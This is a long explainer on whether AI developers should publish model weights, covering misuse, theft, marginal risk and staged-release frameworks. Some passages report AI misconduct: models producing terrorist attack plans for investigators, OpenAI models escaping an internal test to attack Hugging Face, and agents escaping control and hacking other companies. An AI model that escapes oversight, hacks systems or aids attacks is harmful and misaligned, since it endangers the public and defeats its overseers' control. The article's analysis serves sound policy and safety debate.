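| 10,000 | More than 99% | 10% | 2% |

Even skilled attackers can fall far short of their aims. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and had a lot of money, yet its nerve gas attack on the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Nobody knows the value of N, and many of the people included in it could try to use a closed model, so only part of the risk comes from publication.

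The numbers argument therefore can't show by itself that a release is dangerous, but it does show that the danger depends heavily on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with their other means. If a model could raise thousands of unskilled people to the level of the skilled ten, the last column of the table would turn into one of the other two.

### Bostrom's urn and the non-proliferation argument

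The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this reasoning its best-known general form in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear explosion had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept such materials from the public, and a few people in any large population would have used them to cause an explosion.

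Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. The danger arises because states can't reliably prevent crimes in advance, the world can't reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

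One remedy Bostrom considers is preventive policing so thorough that it would require constant surveillance of almost everyone. Much of the appeal of withholding weights is that keeping a few sets of files private is a modest measure by comparison. It works only while few organisations can produce an equivalent model. More of them will be able to as training becomes cheaper, so withholding weights postpones the danger without removing it.

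*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, turned the idea into a policy. The paper compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose spread the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit even though they were enemies in the Cold War. Neither gained anything from a terrorist group with a bomb. The paper argues that rival states likewise share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

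Their programme mirrors each part of weapons control. Governments would track advanced AI chips as they do uranium and plutonium. Developers would protect weights as states protect weapon designs, and would build technical safeguards into the systems they offer to the public. A separate part of the strategy addresses competition between the great powers through deterrence. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme through sabotage, since the two leading AI powers, the US and China, both have nuclear weapons.

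The nuclear comparison fails in two respects. Plutonium is scarce, hard to make and detectable, while weights can be copied in any quantity. Preventing the first loss is therefore more important, but non-proliferation can also fail completely after a single one. And a bomb design has almost no peaceful use, whereas weights that might help an attacker can also help a hospital, so withholding them gives up more benefits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar difficulty by promising other countries access to civilian nuclear technology. A developer can similarly sell access to its model without releasing the weights, though customers then depend on that company and its government.

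### How theft differs from publication

In the illustration, publication raises N, while theft may raise it by only one. The danger of a theft depends on who the thief is. A state intelligence service already has the laboratories, hackers and money that most downloaders lack, so it is much more likely to succeed at whatever it attempts. But others can retaliate against its territory and government, which gives it strong reasons not to start an epidemic. It is more likely to use a stolen model for espionage, sabotage or weapons research, or to speed up its own AI programme.

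If a thief keeps stolen weights secret, the developer may go on believing it has a lead, and governments may plan on that basis. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, some analysts think espionage could make any country's advantage in AI short-lived. If they are right, a leading company can't count on having spare months for safety work, even if its published results are far ahead.

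The thief may also share the weights or lose them to someone else. Other digital weapons have spread this way. The US National Security Agency kept a tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in April 2017. Within a month, North Korean hackers had used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Stolen weights could spread the same way, and the numbers argument would then apply in full to a model that its developer had never prepared for release.

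The Center for AI Safety lists accidental leaks and theft of AI systems among the ways a careless organisation could cause a catastrophe, and calls for state-of-the-art information security. The case for guarding weights is easier to accept than the case for withholding them, because even a company that publishes most of its models has reason to protect one it hasn't finished testing.

### Terrorists and other non-state groups

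Most advocates of withholding weights have terrorist groups or lone extremists in mind as the attackers. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, starts from the premise that a biological, chemical or cyber attack has already happened and works back to the mistakes that allowed it. It examines the choices of developers, distributors and governments, describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine falsifiable predictions.

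Casper, one of the paper's authors, explained the reasoning in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Pazzanese (2026). The paper defines a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The authors took these thresholds from the kind of language that some AI laws use. Casper considers the likely methods fairly predictable, namely the biological, chemical and cyber attacks that companies and government institutes already test for. He predicts that the model involved will probably be either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

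The prediction about the model rules out only one possibility, a closed model with good safeguards. To test it fairly, someone would have to judge the safeguards before an attack, because any safeguard will look poor afterwards. The prediction also groups badly protected closed models with open ones, so it supports better safeguards at least as much as it supports withholding weights. An attack that killed 51 people would be terrible, but far smaller than the disasters Bostrom has in mind.

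Closed models do fail in this way. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in US cities and strikes on the power grid, when its investigators prompted them. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes this test alongside interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They told Juelich, who also co-wrote the Belfer paper, that the group had begun using AI years earlier. An advocate of withholding can answer that a closed developer can fix what the investigators found, but until it does, closed weights offer less protection than the argument assumes.

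The UK nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism tested over 130 models, and three in five failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). In an earlier pilot with 27 models, the two safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. But two models stripped of their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. An open-weight model can therefore behave well when its developer releases it, but comply with harmful requests after someone removes its safety training.

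Many specialists in terrorism doubt that AI will transform the threat. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, argues that many of the feared attacks remain hypothetical and reflect worst-case speculation more than demonstrated use. Terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly expects the effects of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and ranks propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

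Tech Against Terrorism accepts this description of terrorists but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that a model with its refusals removed, running on private hardware, is cheap and easy to adapt, and that no company can see who is using it or cut them off. This argument is persuasive for smaller models. The largest open-weight models need expensive or rented servers, so for now the models that best suit a small group are also less capable. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much attention as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, given terrorists' preference for simple weapons.

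Wars may affect the risk of catastrophic terrorism as much as AI models do. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from such terrorism into how often groups try, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does. It concludes that more wars outside direct great-power rivalry would probably increase the total. It reports moderate confidence in the part of the increase that comes from AI help with planning, and low confidence in the part that comes from AI-enabled coordination. The uncertainty is greatest for biological attacks.

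*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), set out a project to map how malicious non-state groups could obtain AI capabilities, and then to examine whether existing non-proliferation and arms control arrangements could help. By November 2026, *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) had described a growing risk from open-source AI and a policy response that lagged behind it.

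### How far the advocates go

Henry Papadatos, the head of SaferAI, told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks advocates of openness overstate how much the same models help people protect themselves, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. His objection doesn't apply to the many models that lack dangerous capabilities.

Casper's view is mixed. In the subtitle of his talk, he calls powerful open-weight models "wonderful, terrible & inevitable", and he says their benefits for safety research and for spreading power are hard to overstate. He wants developers to remove hazardous material from training data, test how models behave after tampering, and report what they have done. Tech Against Terrorism likewise says it is not arguing against publishing weights as such, but it wants developers to test before release how easily someone could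 strip out a model's refusals.

Anthropic used to complain about open-weight models mainly because it believed competitors had copied its technology. It now gives safety as its main worry, according to The Next Web, though it says it has never sought a ban. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers to free rivals of similar quality. It had the same commercial interest when it complained about copying, so outsiders can infer little about its motives from the change of emphasis and have to judge its safety argument by the evidence of what the models can do.

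## The case for publishing weights

Most people who want open-weight models to stay available accept that criminals can misuse them and that nobody can recall them. They argue that leaving the best AI to a few companies is dangerous too, and that publication has benefits a hosted service can't match. Many add that a release makes little difference to attackers who can already get similar help elsewhere.

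### The companies' letter of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported 25 signatories that day. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50 companies, and by 3 August there were more than 270 signatories. The signatories include OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are closed, but not Anthropic.

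The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power.

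One passage in the letter recommends cheap, specialised models for most work, "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". In context, this is advice about cost, and nothing in the letter reserves frontier models for closed developers. The Center for AI Safety, however, takes the passage to mean that the signatories aren't asking for every model to be open. Huang wrote the same day that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models". The signatories don't discuss whether a developer should publish a model with dangerous capabilities, the question that matters most to people who favour withholding weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, makes a similar complaint, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

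### Concentrated power

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the argument about power that July in a Wall Street Journal article, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). He warned that if only a handful of institutions have superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, they will come to control economics, science and politics even if they mean well. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argued, that person could win in court with a bad case, but he thought courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. In a longer essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, he applied the same reasoning to hacking. He also wrote that the most dangerous scenario for human control of AI would be one in which leading companies trained powerful models and kept them for themselves.

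The lawyer example works because the two sides in a court case can use the same tool against each other. In other fields, attack may be much easier than defence. Dario Amodei raised this objection in his July statement for Anthropic. He worried that capable models might help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defences would take years to put in place. Zuckerberg partly concedes the point. In his article, he recommends "full access" for most risks, such as those in cybersecurity, but for biological risks he calls for governments and other institutions to coordinate on deploying capable models responsibly.

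Giving everyone access also doesn't require publishing weights. Zuckerberg plans to reach billions of people through Meta's own services, which would leave Meta in charge of what the models do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that publishing weights lets anyone change the rules a model follows, whereas the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable.

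*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) uses the risk of theft to argue for openness. According to the essay, if developers keep their models closed, only groups rich enough to train a model or unscrupulous enough to steal one will have the most powerful technology, and such groups could become more powerful than any state. This argument weakens as developers get better at protecting their weights.

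Open weights spread power unevenly through the industry. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to increase competition among companies that build on models, but not among the few that supply the chips. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and to rival chips. The purchase would still give the leading AI chipmaker control of the main channel for distributing open-weight models.

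### Independent safety research

Some safety research requires the weights, because a researcher using a closed service can usually only send requests and study the answers. Kapoor and colleagues write that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an earlier experiment on them. A closed model's safeguards can also interfere with research. One team needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. But some studies, such as tracing how a bias got into a model, also require the training data.

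The July letter goes further and suggests that openness may make AI safer overall, as its signatories believe it did for software. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer who finds a bug in open-source code can often point to the faulty lines and offer a correction, while a flaw in a model may be spread across billions of numbers, and finding it doesn't show how to remove it. Amodei disputes that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and thinks the opposite at least as likely, though neither side offers a measurement.

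In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate a cyberattack after closed models refused to process the evidence. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued in CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation"* (2026) that the world is safer when attackers and defenders have similar capabilities. The attack came from two OpenAI models, one of them not yet released, that had escaped an internal test, and Delangue also sees it as proof that keeping models closed doesn't prevent harm. The attack does show that withholding a model can't protect people from an accident at its developer, but it is little evidence of what criminals would do with the same model after publication.

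### Competition and cost

Published weights let a company build on an advanced model without paying to train one. They also limit what closed developers can charge. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, a software company that signed the letter, told Fortune that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites an estimate that about €1 billion invested in open-source software in the EU in 2018 produced an economic impact of €65–95 billion, and suggests that open-weight AI might have a similar effect. The comparison is optimistic because many programmers can improve the same piece of software together, which is harder with open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open developers generally don't see how people use their models, and that users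 are spread across many customised versions, so each improvement reaches fewer of them.

By August 2025 developers had shared over 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 from Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Kapoor and colleagues think customised open models could reduce the risk of one flaw making a huge number of AI systems vulnerable at once, as happened to computers with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in widely used processors. However, models derived from the same original may share its flaws.

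The supply of open weights depends on companies that can afford to give away expensive models. Meta was long the best-known American example, but in 2025 it delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed. In his August essay, Zuckerberg promised only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

### Private and local use

A person who runs a model on their own computer doesn't have to trust a company's promise to keep their data private, as customers of a hosted service do. The Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI* describes a free transcription tool that downloads the weights to the user's machine, so a reporter can transcribe a confidential interview without sending the recording to anyone.

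Running a model locally also protects users from losing access, as Claude Fable 5's customers did when it was suspended in June 2026. Honest users benefit from the same irreversibility of release that worries advocates of withholding weights. This protection matters most to organisations that build a model into their daily work, and the letter's signatories stress that such customers fear being locked into a single provider.

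### National influence

Companies often build their products around whichever model they can download, and they may keep its conventions for years. Meta's Llama models were becoming an industry standard this way by early 2025. A model can also carry its developer's political views, and Zuckerberg wants the leading systems to reflect democratic values. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

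China is already ahead in model downloads. Delangue told CNBC that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, more than any other country's, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. Downloads are a rough guide to influence, since they don't show what people use the models for.

The supporters' arguments about China partly conflict. Huang and Delangue say that American companies can safely modify Chinese models and run them on their own machines, and Hugging Face's defence relied on Nvidia's modified version of one. If removing unwanted foreign influence is that easy, it matters less which country publishes the best model. Amodei thinks the focus on openness is mistaken. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the US and use them for war or repression, which it could do without publishing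 anything.

### Who stands to gain

Huang's commercial interest is clear from his comment in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026): "Free AI should be great for chips." Replit builds products on other companies' models and benefits when they are cheap. Hugging Face distributes the weights that Delangue wants governments to leave alone. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which also sells closed models, may worry that the government will decide which models companies can offer.

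Closed developers would gain from restrictions. Amodei acknowledges that a ban on using Chinese open-weight models would protect US companies from competition. He opposes such a ban but supports limits on chips and distillation that would slow many of the same competitors. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow.

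### Marginal risk

To judge whether a release adds much danger, someone has to compare the world with it to the world without it. Kapoor and colleagues call the difference marginal risk:

**marginal risk = risk with the open release − risk without it**

The world without the release still contains closed models, search engines and older tools. "Marginal" here means "additional", so a marginal risk can be large. The paper's 25 authors include staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, as well as many academics. They propose six steps for assessing any kind of misuse, and one of their own examples is the use of AI to search for flaws in software:

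| Step | Question | Answer for software flaws in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can exploit |
| Existing risk | How serious is the problem without open models? | Already serious: automated tools have existed for years, and an attacker needs only one flaw |
| Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Several layers of protection, defenders' own searches, and rewards for reporting flaws |
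| Evidence of added risk | What do open models change? | No known case of criminals succeeding this way; a closed model's host could monitor searches but might not recognise the malicious ones |
| Ease of new defences | Can defenders adapt? | Yes, they can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer? | Defenders losing access to the best tools or failing to use them, or better models shifting the balance towards attackers |

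Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. The method doesn't always favour openness. When they applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. People were fine-tuning open models to depict particular victims, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and good defences were hard to find.

The answer for software flaws is out of date because models such as Claude Mythos Preview are far better at finding them than anything available in early 2024. The last three steps therefore need new evidence. Tse and colleagues also note that a comparison made on release day can miss harm that develops later, for instance through other people's fine-tuning.

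Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those studies therefore showed neither that open models increase the danger nor that they are safe. Even a complete assessment can't settle whether to publish, because the steps don't compare a release's benefits with its risks. They also leave out unforeseen dangers, and the paper excludes scenarios in which AI itself takes over. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

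### When each release becomes the next baseline

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer may publish any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%, and that each release then counts as part of the existing risk. If every release adds the full 10%, the risk is 2.6 times its original level after ten releases and almost 11 times after 25, though each release obeyed the rule. If developers had to measure the increase from the original level instead, the second release would break the rule.

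The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects especially to judging open-weight models only against earlier ones, since developers can't withdraw released weights if the total risk turns out to be too high. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

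A related problem arises when two developers are about to publish equally dangerous models. Each can correctly say that its own release adds almost no danger, because the other model will be available anyway, so the danger they create together is not counted against either release. Something close to this happened after OpenAI released gpt-oss, having judged that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

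Closed developers use this reasoning too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, mentioned comparisons with competitors' models in their safety policies. Such provisions could let a company relax its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that no regulator would let an aviation company cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

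Defenders of the marginal-risk approach reply that a fixed baseline can put careful developers at a disadvantage without protecting anyone. If an equally capable model is already available for download, withholding another one deprives people of its benefits but doesn't stop an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", but notes that a fixed one could handicap developers whose competitors take fewer precautions.

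Another reply is that society would notice the increase. The Astral Codex Ten post argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably frighten governments into acting before a huge one became possible. Its author, who is neutral on open weights, acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there might be no small attack first. A ban after the first attack would also leave existing copies in circulation.

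The reply about fixed baselines is persuasive for one developer deciding about one model, but it doesn't answer the objection for the industry as a whole, because somebody still has to keep track of the total risk. Developers could keep using marginal risk for individual releases if they or a government also set an upper limit on total risk, measured from a fixed date. But total risk is much harder to measure than the difference in risk between two models.

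### Should open models stay behind the frontier?

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before releasing GPT-5, a stronger closed model. The AI Frontiers commentary, published later that month on a platform run by the Center for AI Safety, describes this as part of an unspoken consensus that companies should publish weaker models and keep the best ones closed. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce, and when the evidence for that risk meets a minimum level of confidence.

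The commentary argues partly from the other obstacles an attacker faces. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can refuse to sell fertiliser or synthetic DNA. The commentary also argues that licensing and liability rules favour closed developers, who can control what customers do with their models. If the best models remain closed, workers and small businesses will have to rent essential technology from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism".

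Delangue similarly argues for regulating finished applications rather than model weights. "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars," he wrote. This approach works well for an AI hiring tool, whose maker has to obey employment law, but badly for a criminal who runs a downloaded model in private, because there is no application company for a regulator to inspect.

The commentary accepts some precautions at the frontier. If necessary, governments could require developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes, and document why they decided to publish. Amodei's proposal is similar. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The two proposals differ over how much doubt should count against a release. The commentary supports restricting a model only on confident evidence of harm, whereas developers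 such as Anthropic have added safeguards because they couldn't rule harm out.

The commentary's factual premise in 2025, that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", has also weakened. A year later, Anthropic was treating one of its own models as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. That wouldn't automatically justify a restriction under the commentary's standard, but it makes the standard easier to meet.

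The further open models are kept behind the frontier, the more their users lose. If the lag is only a few months, a hospital or small business loses little by waiting for an open version of the latest model, but the public also has only those months to prepare for anything dangerous the model can do.

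## Conditional release, and the view that weights are not the main danger

Some people accept parts of both cases and would make how widely a developer shares each model depend on its test results. Others think that what the leading AI companies are doing with models they haven't released is a more urgent danger, and that the argument about weights distracts from it.

### Matching access to risk

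The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes several levels of access. Most models would stay free to download. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers whose credentials the developer has checked could download the weights. Medical databases such as UK Biobank protect health data in a similar way. A wider group could use the model in a sandbox, where they could run experiments without holding the weights. If none of these arrangements is safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

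Checking credentials doesn't guarantee that the weights stay with the people who passed the check, as the apparent leak of LLaMA suggests. A sandbox avoids this problem, but it may prevent research that needs direct access to the weights.

Under the proposal, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute would set the thresholds, with help from specialists in chemical weapons and other fields. A developer could then present a safety case, which links a precise claim about a model's safety to the evidence for it. The proposal gives no figures for the thresholds, so a developer couldn't yet use it to decide whether to release a particular model.

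### Describing the attacker before the test

The result of a safety test depends partly on what kind of attacker the testers imagine using the model. Zhang wants developers to describe that attacker in writing before testing begins, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

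Zhang examined the safety policies of 12 developers and found that few describe attackers in this much detail. The AI company Magic came closest, describing an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies describe the attacker only as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and three describe no attacker. The 12 do not include DeepSeek or MiniMax, which publish their weights and so most need to think about attackers in advance.

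These details can change the result of a test. Suppose a model completes a difficult step in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who can make five attempts has about a 23% chance of at least one success, and one who can make 100 has a more than 99% chance. A tester might therefore pass a model if they assume a poor and hurried attacker, but would fail it if they assume a patient one.

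Zhang doesn't try to settle how much risk is acceptable or when a developer should release a model in stages. A written profile makes a test result easier to interpret, but the developer still needs a rule for acting on it.

### From test results to a decision

Tse and colleagues offer such a rule. They sort models into three zones. A developer can publish green models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow models, and should suspend the release of red ones. They set the threshold for danger lower for open weights than for a closed model, because releasing the weights removes the controls of a hosted service. The developer must test what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do after tampering with it, and assess the marginal risk of releasing it.

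The developer then weighs the model's abilities against who might misuse it, how people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because of this last factor, the same model could move from yellow to green if, for example, suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening all orders. The framework has no formula for combining these considerations, so the developer makes an overall judgement. Tse and colleagues accept that developers with different attitudes to risk will reach different conclusions about the same model.

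Suppose a developer has trained a model about as capable as the best closed ones and wants to publish its weights. The developer describes a hypothetical attacking team of three biology graduates with a rented laboratory, $50,000 and a year to work. Testers remove the model's refusals, then watch people with similar backgrounds use it on harmless tasks that resemble the hardest steps in weapons work. They also measure how well the model finds flaws in common software.

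| What the developer learns | Zone | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds little to what the team could do with existing models, and finds few new software flaws | Green | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| It adds little in biology, but finds many serious software flaws that companies could fix within months | Yellow | Gives security teams access first, then offers a hosted service, and publishes the weights later if a new assessment supports it |
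| It gets the team past a step that would otherwise have stopped them | Red | Suspends the release, tries to remove the dangerous knowledge, and tests again |
| It looked green, but a year after publication somebody finds a way to bring out a dangerous ability | Red, after release | Cannot recall the weights, but can ask websites to delete copies and can warn governments and DNA suppliers |

### Delaying publication

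A developer can also delay releasing weights to help defenders prepare. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026 because the model had both peaceful and harmful uses. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, the company first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then gave more people access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

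The delay helps only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model:

**defenders' head start = date anyone first publishes such a model − date defenders get access**

If security teams get a model on 1 March and its developer plans to publish it on 1 September, they have six months to prepare, or three if a rival publishes a similar model on 1 June. Delaying release is most useful for software, because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. It is less useful for biology, where developing and approving a vaccine is likely to take longer than a company is willing to wait.

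### Self-assessment, late discoveries and rivals

These proposals leave much of the judgement to the company that wants to publish. The Centre for Future Generations points out that developers alone decide whether to release weights, without shared standards. Z.AI helped write a framework under which companies like itself choose the zone, and it has a commercial interest in that choice. Companies can also ignore their own frameworks. The Centre also notes that Meta published Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework didn't commit it to publishing one. Independent reviewers would reduce the conflict of interest if the developer couldn't overrule them.

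Even an independent reviewer has no test that can prove a model safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

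When results are this inconclusive, whether a model is released depends on the burden of proof. The Centre for Future Generations wants developers to publish only models they have shown to be safe, which would keep a model with inconclusive results closed. A company under commercial pressure has reason to withhold only models it has shown to be dangerous.

A model's abilities can also grow after its release as people find better ways to use it. In February 2025, researchers published a set of 1,000 worked examples that could cheaply turn older open-weight models into reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Meta had released one such older model, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024, when outside testers had no such method. Even a careful and accurate assessment on release day could therefore have failed to predict what the model would later be able to do.

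The hardest problem for any developer that holds back is that its rivals may not. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same month, DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 model, which then scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. The Centre for Future Generations cites this contrast to argue that one company's caution achieves little alone. The comparison is only suggestive, because a general index doesn't measure how much a model helps with weapons.

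Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the US should respond by publishing safer models of its own. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, payable only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set performance and safety standards. Hedlin thinks this would also make an agreement with China easier, since both countries would accept limits on their own models. If the US had no open-weight models at the frontier, China might see a proposal for shared rules as an attempt to cripple its industry.

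Unlike the other proposals, the payments would give companies a reason to be careful. They would do less to stop misuse, because an attacker can ignore the safer American model and download whichever one has the weakest safeguards. The agreement with China therefore matters more than the payments.

### The danger inside the leading companies

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, the pseudonymous danielms (2026) argues that the biggest current danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever stronger successors until nobody can contain them. In danielms's view, today's open-weight models aren't intelligent enough to do this, and companies behind the frontier don't have enough computing power to do it with them. The leading companies' internal models are far ahead at AI research, and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening. The post therefore calls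 for a halt to frontier development, which wouldn't require a ban on open weights.

The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. A ban on those models would hurt the company, while a halt at the frontier might help it by giving open-weight models time to catch up. The evidence for a widening gap is hard to check because the post relies on METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic.

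The companies' plans to automate research are much better documented. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much of the work as possible to AI over the next two years. Eventually, people would only read the AI systems' results and reports. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter raised the same prospect.

The companies have already lost control of some of their systems despite keeping the weights private, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents escaped control inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet before they began hacking other companies.

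Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, reports that Axios spoke in November to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed their company could safely release its most capable models, and some people were asking whether to train new ones at all.

Astral Codex Ten adds that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with open weights can't undermine a solution the big companies don't have. If those companies found one, they would have about six months to prepare before an open-weight model caught up with theirs.

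People who hold this view want limits on how companies use their own models. Amodei has suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a stronger one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days first, though not to publish its weights. Public use could expose problems that the company has missed, but the rule would require companies to release models that many employees think are unsafe to release.

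Jeremy Howard, who wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, proposed a different rule in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). The company with the best model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard said the frontier would by definition stop advancing, but it would advance whenever a rival used the model to build a better one. The rule would therefore spread power more evenly without stopping the race. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself, and offered the idea to those who say they do.

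### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders is the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

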